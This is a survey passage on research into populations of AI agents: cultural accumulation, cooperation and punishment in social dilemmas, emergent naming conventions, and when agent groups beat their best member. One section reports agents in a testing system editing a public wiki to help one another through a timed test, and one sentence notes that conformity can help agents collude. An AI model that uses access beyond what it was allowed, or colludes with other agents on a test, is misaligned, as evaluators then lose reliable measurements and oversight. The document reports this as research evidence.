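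In one task, agents had to learn a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. Each generation started with an untrained network and trained for 100,000 steps. It could watch the previous generation perform the task, but less and less often, and by the end of training it worked alone. It was rewarded only for its own guesses. After knowledge had been passed on once, the agents already did better than a lone agent trained for five times as long. Successive generations also outperformed lone agents at finding a hidden sequence of goals on a grid and at planning a short route through 24 cities, though most of the gain in route planning came in the first two generations.

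It is not obvious why a chain should win at all. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which each learner passes on everything it believes and the next learner starts from there. If the first learner has seen evidence $D_1$ and the second sees $D_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)\propto p(D_2\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D_1)$$

where $\theta$ is whatever they are trying to find out. The second learner ends up with the same beliefs as one learner that has seen all the evidence. An ideal chain can therefore match an ideal lone learner with the same evidence, but cannot beat it.

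Cook and colleagues' lone learners settled too early on what they had learned first, a weakness known as primacy bias, while each new generation began without those habits. Resetting part of a lone agent's network also helped, and the best results came from combining resets with a previous generation to watch. Generations therefore help partly because each one starts afresh, which a lone agent can also do, but having predecessors helped further. Selection may also have contributed, since in the grid task the researchers chose the best agent of each generation as the model for the next.

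The agents also learned better when they relied on their teachers only partly. In another version of the experiments, the agents' networks stayed fixed after initial training, and knowledge accumulated only in their short-term memory. Agents whose first teachers had been too accurate accumulated less, because they had learned to rely on copying and explored too little. Agents whose teachers had behaved too randomly never learned to copy well. In the digit task, agents trained with moderately unreliable teachers eventually did better than their teachers.

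### Chains of language-model agents

An agent that runs on a language model can write down what it has learned, so its successor doesn't have to work it out by watching. In *Language and Experience* (2025), agents played ten games and passed written advice down ten generations. Later generations did better than the first in every game except two that the first had already mastered. In two other games, some generations did worse than earlier ones. Those games allowed several strategies, and a message could describe only one, which steered successors away from trying the others. The gains are measured against a first generation with no teacher, which is much easier to beat than Cook and colleagues' lone learner with several lifetimes of practice.

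An agent can also learn from another agent an ability that it could not have developed alone. In *GlossoGen* (2026), only sufficiently strong models could invent a new language, but weaker models could learn some of these languages from them. The paper concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. Learning an existing language is only one of those ingredients, because cumulative culture also requires learners to improve what they receive.

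The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) lived in a simulated world where they could leave artifacts for others to use. Under some conditions they built on earlier artifacts and formed institutions, but under others their societies collapsed or stopped developing. Accumulation depended on a combination of environmental pressure, limits on what each agent could do, and artifacts that everyone could share. Having more agents, or cleverer or more creative ones, was not enough by itself.

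A steady trend across generations may not be caused by selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents could give resources to one another. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and earned more, while those running on GPT-4o became less cooperative. But the strategies newcomers write might drift in one direction regardless of which agents survive to advise them, so the paper's own market experiment included a condition without selection to separate that drift from the effect of selection. Later generations can outperform earlier ones, but this depends on the model, the task and what is passed on.

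### When copying crowds out invention

Somebody must invent a behaviour before others can copy it, but inventing may not benefit the inventor. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) investigated this in *Why Copy Others?* by offering a €10,000 prize for the best strategy in a simulated world. The world contained 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent could try an unknown behaviour, observe another agent's behaviour, or earn a payoff by using a behaviour it already knew. Agents with higher average payoffs had more offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

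The winner among 104 entries learned almost entirely by copying other agents. This surprised the organisers, because copying was no faster than inventing and more prone to error. In fact, 53% of copying moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. But agents tended to use the best behaviour they knew, so the behaviours available to copy were better than average. Payoffs followed an exponential distribution, so if a random behaviour was worth 1 on average, the better of two was worth 1.5 and the best of five about 2.3. When the researchers altered the winner so that it could only invent, it came last among the finalists.

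The copiers depended on other agents to invent new behaviours. When every agent in a population used the same strategy, the strategies that had done best in the tournament tended to produce the lowest average payoffs. Rendell and colleagues call this effect parasitic, because copiers can take over a population and lower its average payoff. Populations made up only of copiers got some new behaviours through copying mistakes, and without those mistakes they could not keep their payoffs high.

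*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a later tournament that tested when agents should improve existing knowledge. Agents that refined behaviours only under certain conditions did best while there was still much to improve, but simple copiers did best once behaviours were highly refined. Members of a complex culture can therefore do better by no longer adding to it, which is a serious problem for the data claim. Rewards for individual success may not be enough to keep a population inventive, even when everyone would benefit from new ideas.

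### Sharing less to discover more

Limiting who shares with whom can protect invention. In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) tested this with groups of ten reinforcement learners. Each had its own copy of a puzzle based on the game Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements such as earth and water to make new ones. The agents shared samples from their stored experiences, so a recipient could learn from another agent's actions and rewards almost as if they were its own.

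One puzzle had two lines of invention, and following either to its end brought a reasonable reward. The best solution was to stop partway along both and combine their products, which opened a third line. When all ten agents shared with one another, no group found this solution. Agents in a ring, each sharing with two neighbours, found it in 20% of runs. "Dynamic" groups, in which agents worked in pairs and sometimes visited other pairs, did best, finding it in 65%.

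Sharing with everyone made each agent's stored experience more varied but the group less varied. The agents tended to pursue the same line, so no agent had the other half of the solution. When agents shared in pairs, they could follow different lines long enough for a visiting agent to bring the two together. Adding agents improved the partly connected groups but made the fully connected ones worse. This qualifies the idea that a collective brain grows more inventive as more of its members are in contact.

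Sharing did not help on every puzzle. On the puzzle with two lines of invention, the dynamic groups' lead over ten agents that shared nothing was not statistically significant. On a puzzle with only one line, sharing brought no benefit. The evidence for sharing was clearest on a puzzle with ten lines, only one of which led to the best result. There the dynamic groups did significantly better than every alternative, including the agents that shared nothing.

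Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, found the same advantage when language models played Little Alchemy 2. Groups whose connections changed over time discovered more than groups in which everyone was always connected, even though language models start with far more shared knowledge of how real materials combine than the reinforcement learners did.

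## How do cooperation, norms and conventions arise in populations of agents?

The agents that shared discoveries in Little Alchemy lost nothing by sharing, but cooperation is harder when it leaves the cooperator worse off. Suppose the five members of a group each have 10 units of money. Each can keep the money or pay it into a common fund, which doubles whatever it receives and divides the result equally among all five, including those who paid nothing. A member who contributes 10 units adds 20 to the payout but gets back only 4, so contributing costs that member 6 and leaves the group as a whole 10 better off. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 20. If one member keeps the money while the others contribute, that member ends up with 26 and the others with 16. If nobody contributes, each still has 10.

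This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each member gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Keeping the money is worth 6 units more than contributing, however many of the others contribute. Agents that learn the best reply to the others will therefore end up with 10 units each, when they could have had 20.

A fine of 7 for keeping the money reverses the incentive, because a member who keeps it gains 6 but pays 7. The fine, which somebody has to impose, is a simple institution, meaning a system of rules, norms or roles that changes the incentives of a group's members.

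### Who pays for the fining?

Suppose a member gives up 5 units' worth of time and trouble to fine an offender, and the fine leads the offender to contribute in the next round, which gives every member 4 more units. The member who imposed the fine ends up 1 unit worse off, while the three who did nothing gain 4 each. If the offender contributes for two rounds, the member who imposed the fine ends up 3 units ahead, but each member would still rather that someone else did the fining.

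Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. It is a simple case of what Leibo and colleagues call the "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas, which is that solving one dilemma creates another.

However, the new dilemma may be much smaller than the old one. Contributors give up 6 units in every round, whereas those who impose fines give up something only when there is an offender, and there are no offenders if the threat works. The saving is smaller where keeping watch takes a lot of resources. According to Leibo and colleagues, the problem remains even if people help with enforcement to protect their reputations, because somebody must then keep track of reputations, and cheats have a reason to fake them.

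They also cite evidence that societies without a state disapprove of people who leave the punishing to others, so the second-order problem is real enough for people to have norms (shared standards of behaviour, upheld by approval and sanction) about it. But if each dilemma in the series is smaller than the last, the later ones soon stop mattering, and the series would do little to keep a population learning.

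### Peace and apples

Learners may be able to resolve a social dilemma on their own. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) tested this with twelve agents that collect apples in a field. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four are nearby, and a 1% chance if one or two are. If none are nearby, no apple can grow there until the next game. Everyone gains if the group leaves some apples unpicked, even though each agent gains by picking the next one.

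An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably, but a group had more difficulty. For about the first 900 games, the agents slowly improved at finding apples, and apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became so efficient that they stripped the field halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start, when they had moved at random. The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

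The recovery came from agents knocking each other out of the game. Every agent had a beam that removed whoever it hit for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either side. At first the agents learned to ignore the beam, but once apples became scarce, they learned to knock out rivals and take the apples themselves. With several agents out of the game at any time, the group picked fewer apples in total, so the field had time to regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the game ended.

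In another version, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It learned to guard a small territory and harvest it sustainably, and it collected more than the others, which generally stripped the rest of the field. When all the agents had beams and the map contained walled areas with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took far more than its share, and on one such map the others never caught up.

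The researchers built in the beam and the way apples grow, but the agents learned when to use the beam, whom to use it on and, on some maps, how to hold territory. This is good evidence that trial and error can rescue a shared resource, but poor evidence that it produces cooperation, because the agents were removing competitors rather than punishing greed. Late in training, the beam created a new social dilemma, since each agent did better by using it whatever the others did, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had left it alone.

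### Agents that dislike inequality

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) made each agent's reward depend partly on how the others were doing. Groups of five agents played two games, Harvest and Cleanup, which later became part of Melting Pot, a collection of tests for social behaviour. Harvest resembles Perolat and colleagues' apple field. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another lose 50.

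Ordinary reinforcement learners did badly in both games. The researchers then changed what the agents were trying to maximise, using a formula adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,\,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,\,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward that agent $i$ has just received, $N$ is the number of agents, and $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older rewards count for less. The term with $\alpha$ penalises an agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The term with $\beta$ penalises it for having more, which they compare to guilt.

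Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 2 each. With $\alpha=5$, the value that worked best, each of the four incurs an envy penalty of $\tfrac{5}{4}\times 8=10$ points at every step. If one of them gives up 1 point to fine the leader 50, its penalty drops to 3.75. Fining now benefits the agent that does it, so the second-order problem disappears.

In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to make the field last, because it learned to fine agents that took too many apples. But the group lost a huge amount of reward to the fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where a fine can discourage an agent from what it is doing but does not make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked better there, and in groups of only guilty agents, two of the five regularly cleared large amounts of waste. But selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones, so most of the group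 had to feel guilt for it to work.

The timing of the penalties also mattered. An agent that strips a field suffers only much later, when no apples are left, and a reinforcement learner has trouble connecting that loss to what it did earlier. Envy and guilt penalise some agent immediately. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed these penalties.

The agents in Harvest learned whom to fine and when, but the researchers had supplied the motive. The policing, which Leibo and colleagues describe as an institution that emerged from learning, was therefore only partly learned. The experiment explains how enforcement can work once agents want to enforce, but not where that desire comes from. Hughes and colleagues suggest letting that motive evolve.

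### Why a pointless rule can be useful

Human societies enforce many rules that seem to benefit nobody, such as rules about dress. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls these "silly rules", in contrast to important rules such as speed limits, which protect other people. In its mathematical model, groups with more silly rules do better if following the rules is no burden. In simulations where following them was a burden, groups with many silly rules were less likely to collapse when members suddenly, and wrongly, lost faith that others would punish offenders, provided the burden was small. When someone breaks a dress code, members can see whether others still enforce rules, and the breach itself does little harm.

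*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) brought the idea to reinforcement learning, and Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so the agents struggled to learn which berry was harmful. The researchers made that berry taboo by giving any agent that ate one a visible mark and rewarding other agents for punishing it.

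The agents avoided poison better when eating it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. They did better still with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, because having more offenders around gave them more practice at recognising and punishing violations. Agents learned to obey the rules only after others had learned to enforce them, so faster learning by the enforcers helped everyone.

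Here the researchers built in both the rules and the reward for enforcing them, and the agents learned how to enforce and follow the rules. In Harvest, the researchers built in envy. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, which had no built-in motive for punishing greed, the agents fought for their own benefit. Together the three experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to carry out a norm, but much weaker evidence that a population of selfish learners will create one.

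### Language models share a lake

Language models don't start from nothing in this way, because their training text includes a great deal about fairness, fishing quotas and the tragedy of the commons. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps. In one simulation, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit, so the agents can take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If they take 15 each, 25 tonnes remain, and the next month starts with 50.

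Only the most powerful models kept the resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was important to success. Failures came largely from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of a catch. Agents did significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Curvo and colleagues (2025) repeated key experiments and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. They found that large models could cooperate without the prompt, but smaller ones needed it.

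These agents already had ideas about restraint when the game began, and the group's discussions helped them apply those ideas. Their networks did not change during the game, so they did not learn restraint from the consequences of their actions, as reinforcement learners must. More capable models may not always share better, though. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) considers devices from different developers that compete for scarce resources, such as charging slots or priority in traffic.

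### Agreeing on a name

Many social problems are easier to solve than sharing a lake. For example, a country can drive on the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. A convention is one of several equally good ways of acting that a group has settled on. Nobody gains by breaking it, so it needs no fines, but the group still has to reach it.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a naming game to study how conventions arise. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its instructions do not mention that it belongs to a group.

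Groups of agents running on each of four models settled on a single letter, and with three of the models they did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The agents in each pair were trying only to match each other, and agreement across the whole group was a by-product.

Some of the ten letters won much more often than they would if all were equally good. Sometimes the agents' initial preferences explained this. When the whole alphabet was available, agents strongly preferred A from the start, and A became the convention. But groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents still favoured particular letters, even though neither model had a detectable preference among the ten before play began. The researchers call this "collective bias".

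They traced its origin in Llama 3.1 by offering only two letters, Q and M. On its first turn, the model chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. On its second turn, it almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a failure, and its choices were still close to even overall. On the third turn, an agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this made M more common, so agents met M more often, and the group drifted towards it.

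The researchers also tested how many stubborn agents were needed to overturn a convention. They started with a group in complete agreement and added agents that always used the other letter. In comparable experiments with people, about 25% of the group had to be stubborn before the rest switched. Among the language models, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. A letter favoured by the collective bias was harder to replace. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without stubborn agents.

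### When a larger group chooses differently

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with four models and pairs of socially loaded words. Interaction sometimes strengthened an existing preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created one where agents had none. For the pair "her" and "his", the models' initial preferences were almost identical, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

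Group size changed the outcome. GPT-4o agents began with no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72% and groups of a hundred in 98%. In small groups, early luck can decide which word the group settles on. In large groups, luck averages out, so even a slight bias toward one word eventually decides the outcome. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay", so testing one agent, or even a pair, would have led to the wrong prediction.

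### A thousand agents follow the majority

The agents in the naming game saw only their own past encounters. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (published in *Science Advances* in 2026), instead showed each agent a list of everyone else's current choices before asking it to choose. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options, and the program then picked agents one at a time to choose again. The agents had no memory, received no reward and were not told to agree.

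Let $m$ measure the balance of opinion, from $-1$ when everyone supports the second option to $1$ when everyone supports the first. For almost all of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

where $\beta$, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ for guilt.) Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another.

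In a group split 60 to 40, $m=0.2$. With $\beta=0$, an agent chooses at random. With $\beta=1$, it joins the majority 60% of the time, so the majority tends to stay the same size. With $\beta=3$, it joins 77% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. A $\beta$ above 1 is not enough for complete agreement, because a few agents will still choose the minority option. The researchers calculate that complete agreement requires $\beta$ to exceed roughly $\tfrac12\ln N$, where $N$ is the size of the group, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

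For most models, agents' tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which agreement became extremely unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally had higher limits. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

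The University of Konstanz's announcement of the result, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the agents to friends choosing a restaurant and to the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can keep up relationships. The comparison is misleading because friends have different tastes and some must give way to reach agreement, while the agents had nothing to give up and could see a complete list of everyone's choices. When the options were "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that even a group unanimously choosing "no" could not reliably persuade them. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says that the results establish a basic ingredient of coordination but do not mean that agents can work together on complex tasks.

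### Group ability or learned habit?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) conclude in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that when conventions appear to emerge among models, the models may simply be reproducing published research they have read. They gave 14 models the rules of the naming game and asked what the models recognised. Most identified a coordination game and knew that players should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

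In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they questioned answered as if it were playing against one partner. If agents rigidly stuck to the first letter that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. Knowing the theory also wouldn't help an agent work out which letter should win, or make it abandon an established convention when a few others did.

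The reply rebuts the claim that the models were following a memorised script, but it is less successful at separating the group's behaviour from that of its members. To simulate large populations, Flint and colleagues recorded how a single model responds to each of the 1,365 possible memories of the two-word game. Simulated groups that used only this record behaved much like groups of real language models. The bias was therefore already present in the individual model's responses to particular histories, and only a test that started with an empty memory would miss it. Interaction determined which histories occurred and how far a small imbalance grew.

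Evidence from outside the laboratory helps separate habits from conventions. In June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's testing system discovered they could edit a small public wiki and used it to help one another with a timed test. Each worked for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed text posted under 1,201 usernames and tracked 17 choices of wording, such as whether to call the fourth round of the test "R4" or "#4".

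Newcomers tended to use each form about as often as it already appeared on the page. But an agent that saw only "confirmed" still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time, while one that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues interpret the 14% as an effect of the model's own habit. The names for rounds were coined on the wiki, so agents had little prior habit and mostly copied what they saw.

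Copying forms in proportion to their frequency is roughly what a majority force of 1 would produce, so nothing pushed the whole wiki towards one form, and each page developed its own fairly consistent style. The evidence is observational because nobody recorded what the agents read, and agents on the same page may have written alike partly because they were doing the same task. However, training data alone does not easily explain why different pages preferred different names.

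Each model tends to copy or to repeat what worked, and probably learned much of this from human text. The convention is a property of the group, because one agent cannot have a convention. This supports only a modest version of the claim that social intelligence is a property of groups. The 24 agents had to agree on a letter, a problem that a single agent would not face because it could pick one at once. The same tendency to conform can also spread a bad opinion or help agents collude. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of a group's intelligence unless the task has a right answer that the group can find more reliably than its members.

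## When does a group of AI agents outperform its best member?

Where a task has a right answer, researchers can check whether a group finds it more reliably than its members do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the condition as

$$g(f_1,\dots,f_n,\mathcal{I})>\max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the result that agent $i$ gets alone on task $x$, and $g$ is the group's result, which also depends on $\mathcal{I}$, the way the agents interact. A committee can beat its average member and still decide worse than its best member would alone, so beating the average is not enough. A common factor in the group's scores, like the one found in human teams, is not enough either.

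The "best member" can mean the agent with the best overall record or whichever agent does best on a given problem. Suppose five agents each solve a hard puzzle 20% of the time. If they work separately, at least one of them succeeds 67% of the time ($1-0.8^5$). If they discuss the puzzle and succeed half the time, the group beats every member's own record but does worse than if the agents had worked separately. Researchers call the stricter comparison, against the 67%, "best of $k$". It makes sense only when there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a proof checker.

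Five agents use roughly five times as much computing as one, and a language model usually does better when it has longer to reason. A fair comparison must therefore give the single agent as much computing as the whole group. Otherwise, the result may show only that more computing helps.

### What a vote can add

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right, which happens with probability

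$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+5(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5\approx 0.683$$

The group is right 68% of the time, more often than any member, because the agents make their mistakes on different questions.

Copies of one language model tend to make their mistakes on the same questions. If five voters are each right 60% of the time and all copy one of them on half the questions, the majority is right on 60% of those questions and 68% of the rest, or 64% overall. Copying also limits the gain from adding voters. A majority of 101 independent voters would be right about 98% of the time, but with the same amount of copying it would be right only 79% of the time. More voters could not raise that above 80%, because half the answers would still depend on a single voter.

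A vote can also waste an expert's knowledge. If one of the five independent voters is right 80% of the time and the others 60%, the majority is right 75% of the time, which is better than four of the members but worse than the expert. Discussion does not reliably fix this. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents gave in to a mistaken majority, or settled on a compromise between the expert's judgement and everyone else's.

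### One large budget or many small ones

Voting improves on a single voter, but the five voters also cost five times as much. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when a fixed budget is better spent on many agents than on one. They measure an agent by its margin over chance, $\mu=2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that it is right. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a margin of 0.2. When the margin is small, they assume that it grows with the agent's computing budget $x$ as

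$$\mu\approx k\,x^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly extra computing improves a single agent. Now divide a total budget $B$ equally among $N$ agents, and combine their answers through layers of majority votes. If the voting multiplies the margin by $N^s$, the group's margin is

$$N^s\cdot k\left(\frac{B}{N}\right)^{\beta}=kB^{\beta}\cdot N^{\,s-\beta}$$

The term $kB^{\beta}$ is the margin one agent would have with the whole budget. The group therefore outperforms that agent exactly when $s > \beta$, at least until the group's accuracy levels off.

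A vote among five agents multiplies a small margin by 1.875 if their errors are independent and by about 1.44 if they copy one another half the time. The voters who were right 60% of the time gained slightly less (their margin rose from 0.2 to 0.365) because the effect weakens as the margin grows. Giving one agent five times the computing multiplies its margin by $5^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the multiplier is 1.62, so the single agent does worse than independent voters but better than voters who copy half the time. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the multiplier is 2.24, and the single agent outperforms both groups.

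Larger groups also have trouble communicating, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. An agent with a context window of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) can take in 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each. A bigger group needs intermediaries to combine the reports, and each layer can lose or garble something. Liu and colleagues prove that there is a sharp threshold in how reliably agents must read the reports. Above it, a small margin over chance grows from one layer to the next, while below it the margin shrinks until, in a deep enough hierarchy, the final answer is no better than a guess. With five reports per intermediary and independent errors, agents are at the threshold when they misread about 23% of the reports.

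These results depend on simple tasks and on a single number for how often errors coincide. Liu and colleagues tested them only in simulations that satisfied the theory's assumptions. The theory is still useful because engineers can measure its inputs: how fast one agent improves with more computing power, how often agents fail together, and how much of a message gets through.

### Five ways to organise the same budget

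*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations of agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested them on six benchmarks, which covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line tasks. For each task, every configuration had the same instructions, tools and total computing.

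One of the five architectures was a single agent. In the "independent" architecture, several agents worked without communicating, and the system combined their results. In the "centralised" one, a coordinating agent assigned work and checked the results, while in the "decentralised" one, the agents exchanged messages directly. The "hybrid" had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

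Compared with a single agent, the results ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial analysis with a coordinator to a 70.0% decline on the planning game with independent agents. These are relative changes, so a single agent's score of 30% would rise to 54% in the best case and fall to 9% in the worst. All four kinds of group did at least 39% worse than a single agent on the planning game. Agents that exchanged messages directly gained 9.2% on web browsing, where it helps to search in several directions at once.

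Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent was right more than about 45% of the time. A more accurate agent leaves fewer errors for others to correct, while coordinating the group still uses part of the token budget. Groups also did worse on tasks that required many tools, such as an office task with 16, because dividing the budget left each agent with too few tokens to use the tools well.

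Mistakes spread much less when work was checked. By Kim and colleagues' measure of errors in the agents' working, independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2, while groups with a coordinator multiplied them by 4.4. Independence helps in the voting example, but a vote cancels errors only when the agents give answers that can be counted against one another. In a long task, a wrong early step changes what the agent sees and does next, and a coordinator that only combines the finished work will include the mistake.

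Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict performance from these factors. It explained only about 37% of the variation in results they had not used to fit it, so the 45% figure is a rough guide. The model was better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. The study is good evidence that the same agents can help or hinder one another depending on the task, but weaker evidence about exactly at what point they start to hinder, particularly for models released since.

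### Why the shape of the task matters

A financial analysis often consists of questions that agents can answer separately, such as how fast sales grew and how much debt a company has. A different agent can look up each answer, and a coordinator can combine them. In a crafting game, by contrast, each step uses up materials and changes what is possible next. Four agents cannot each plan a quarter of the sequence independently, because the third quarter depends on what is left after the second. They have to describe the situation to one another, and every description takes tokens and leaves something out, whereas a single agent can see the whole history.

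Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, represents a task as a network of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it builds on are finished. In his simulation, a typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. The time a step takes rises from 1 unit in the first layer to 10 in the last, so one agent would need about 3,000 units to finish the task. But a chain of steps from the first layer to the last must be done in order and takes about 94 units, so even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 30 times faster than one.

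Chai based the shape of these networks on two real searches for better ways to train AI models. In both, the best training recipe was more than 90% of the way down the network. More agents can try more variations at each stage, but they still have to work through a long series of improvements to reach the best recipe. Extra agents are therefore more useful to an organisation that wants to explore as many variations as possible than to one that wants the best result soon.

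Some tasks are harder to divide than they look. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs along with proofs that the programs work. In one arrangement, up to 16 agents each attempted the whole problem separately, with up to 32 turns each, and one success was enough. In the other, the system split the proof into parts and used up to 128 agents with 8 turns each. The second arrangement therefore allowed twice as many turns in total.

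| Model | Solved by separate agents | Solved by agents that divided the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The parts of such a proof can depend on one another. An agent may find its part impossible to prove because the program is wrong or because the proof needs a stronger assumption about one of the program's loops. Somebody must then change the program, which can affect the other parts. Only Gemini 3 Pro gained from dividing the work, and it had the lowest score of the four models when its agents worked separately. That fits the idea that stronger agents have less to gain from a group, although with only four models it could be a coincidence.

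### Two million agents that rarely answer

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the researchers decided who would work with whom. Li and colleagues used MoltBook, a social network of more than two million AI agents, to test whether collective intelligence would arise without such a design. Agents on MoltBook browse, post and comment without a script. Li and colleagues added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members and posted tasks with known answers, but did not steer the discussion that followed.

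The hardest tasks included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Others required an agent to combine information that different members had posted. In the easiest, each agent only had to add the next number to a count.

The network did far worse on the hard questions than a leading model working alone. It rarely combined scattered information, and most of the counting posts received no reply. Discussions seldom went beyond one reply, and many comments were generic or off-topic. But when agents engaged with scattered information, they often combined it correctly.

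The experiment is strong evidence that numbers alone don't make a group intelligent. Two million agents that don't read one another's posts have no more collective ability than two million separate ones. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what such agents could do together if they tried, because nobody had asked them to solve the problems and they gained nothing by doing so. A fairer human parallel would be a difficult exam question posted on a busy social network, where most people would scroll past it. The comparison was also harsher than the formula requires, since the leading models may have been better than any model the network's members ran on.

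### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The best-known achievement of a group of AI agents is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always do so. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had proved that it need not. A fluid that begins at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can form a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. The proof resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000.

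The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, and agents could send messages only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

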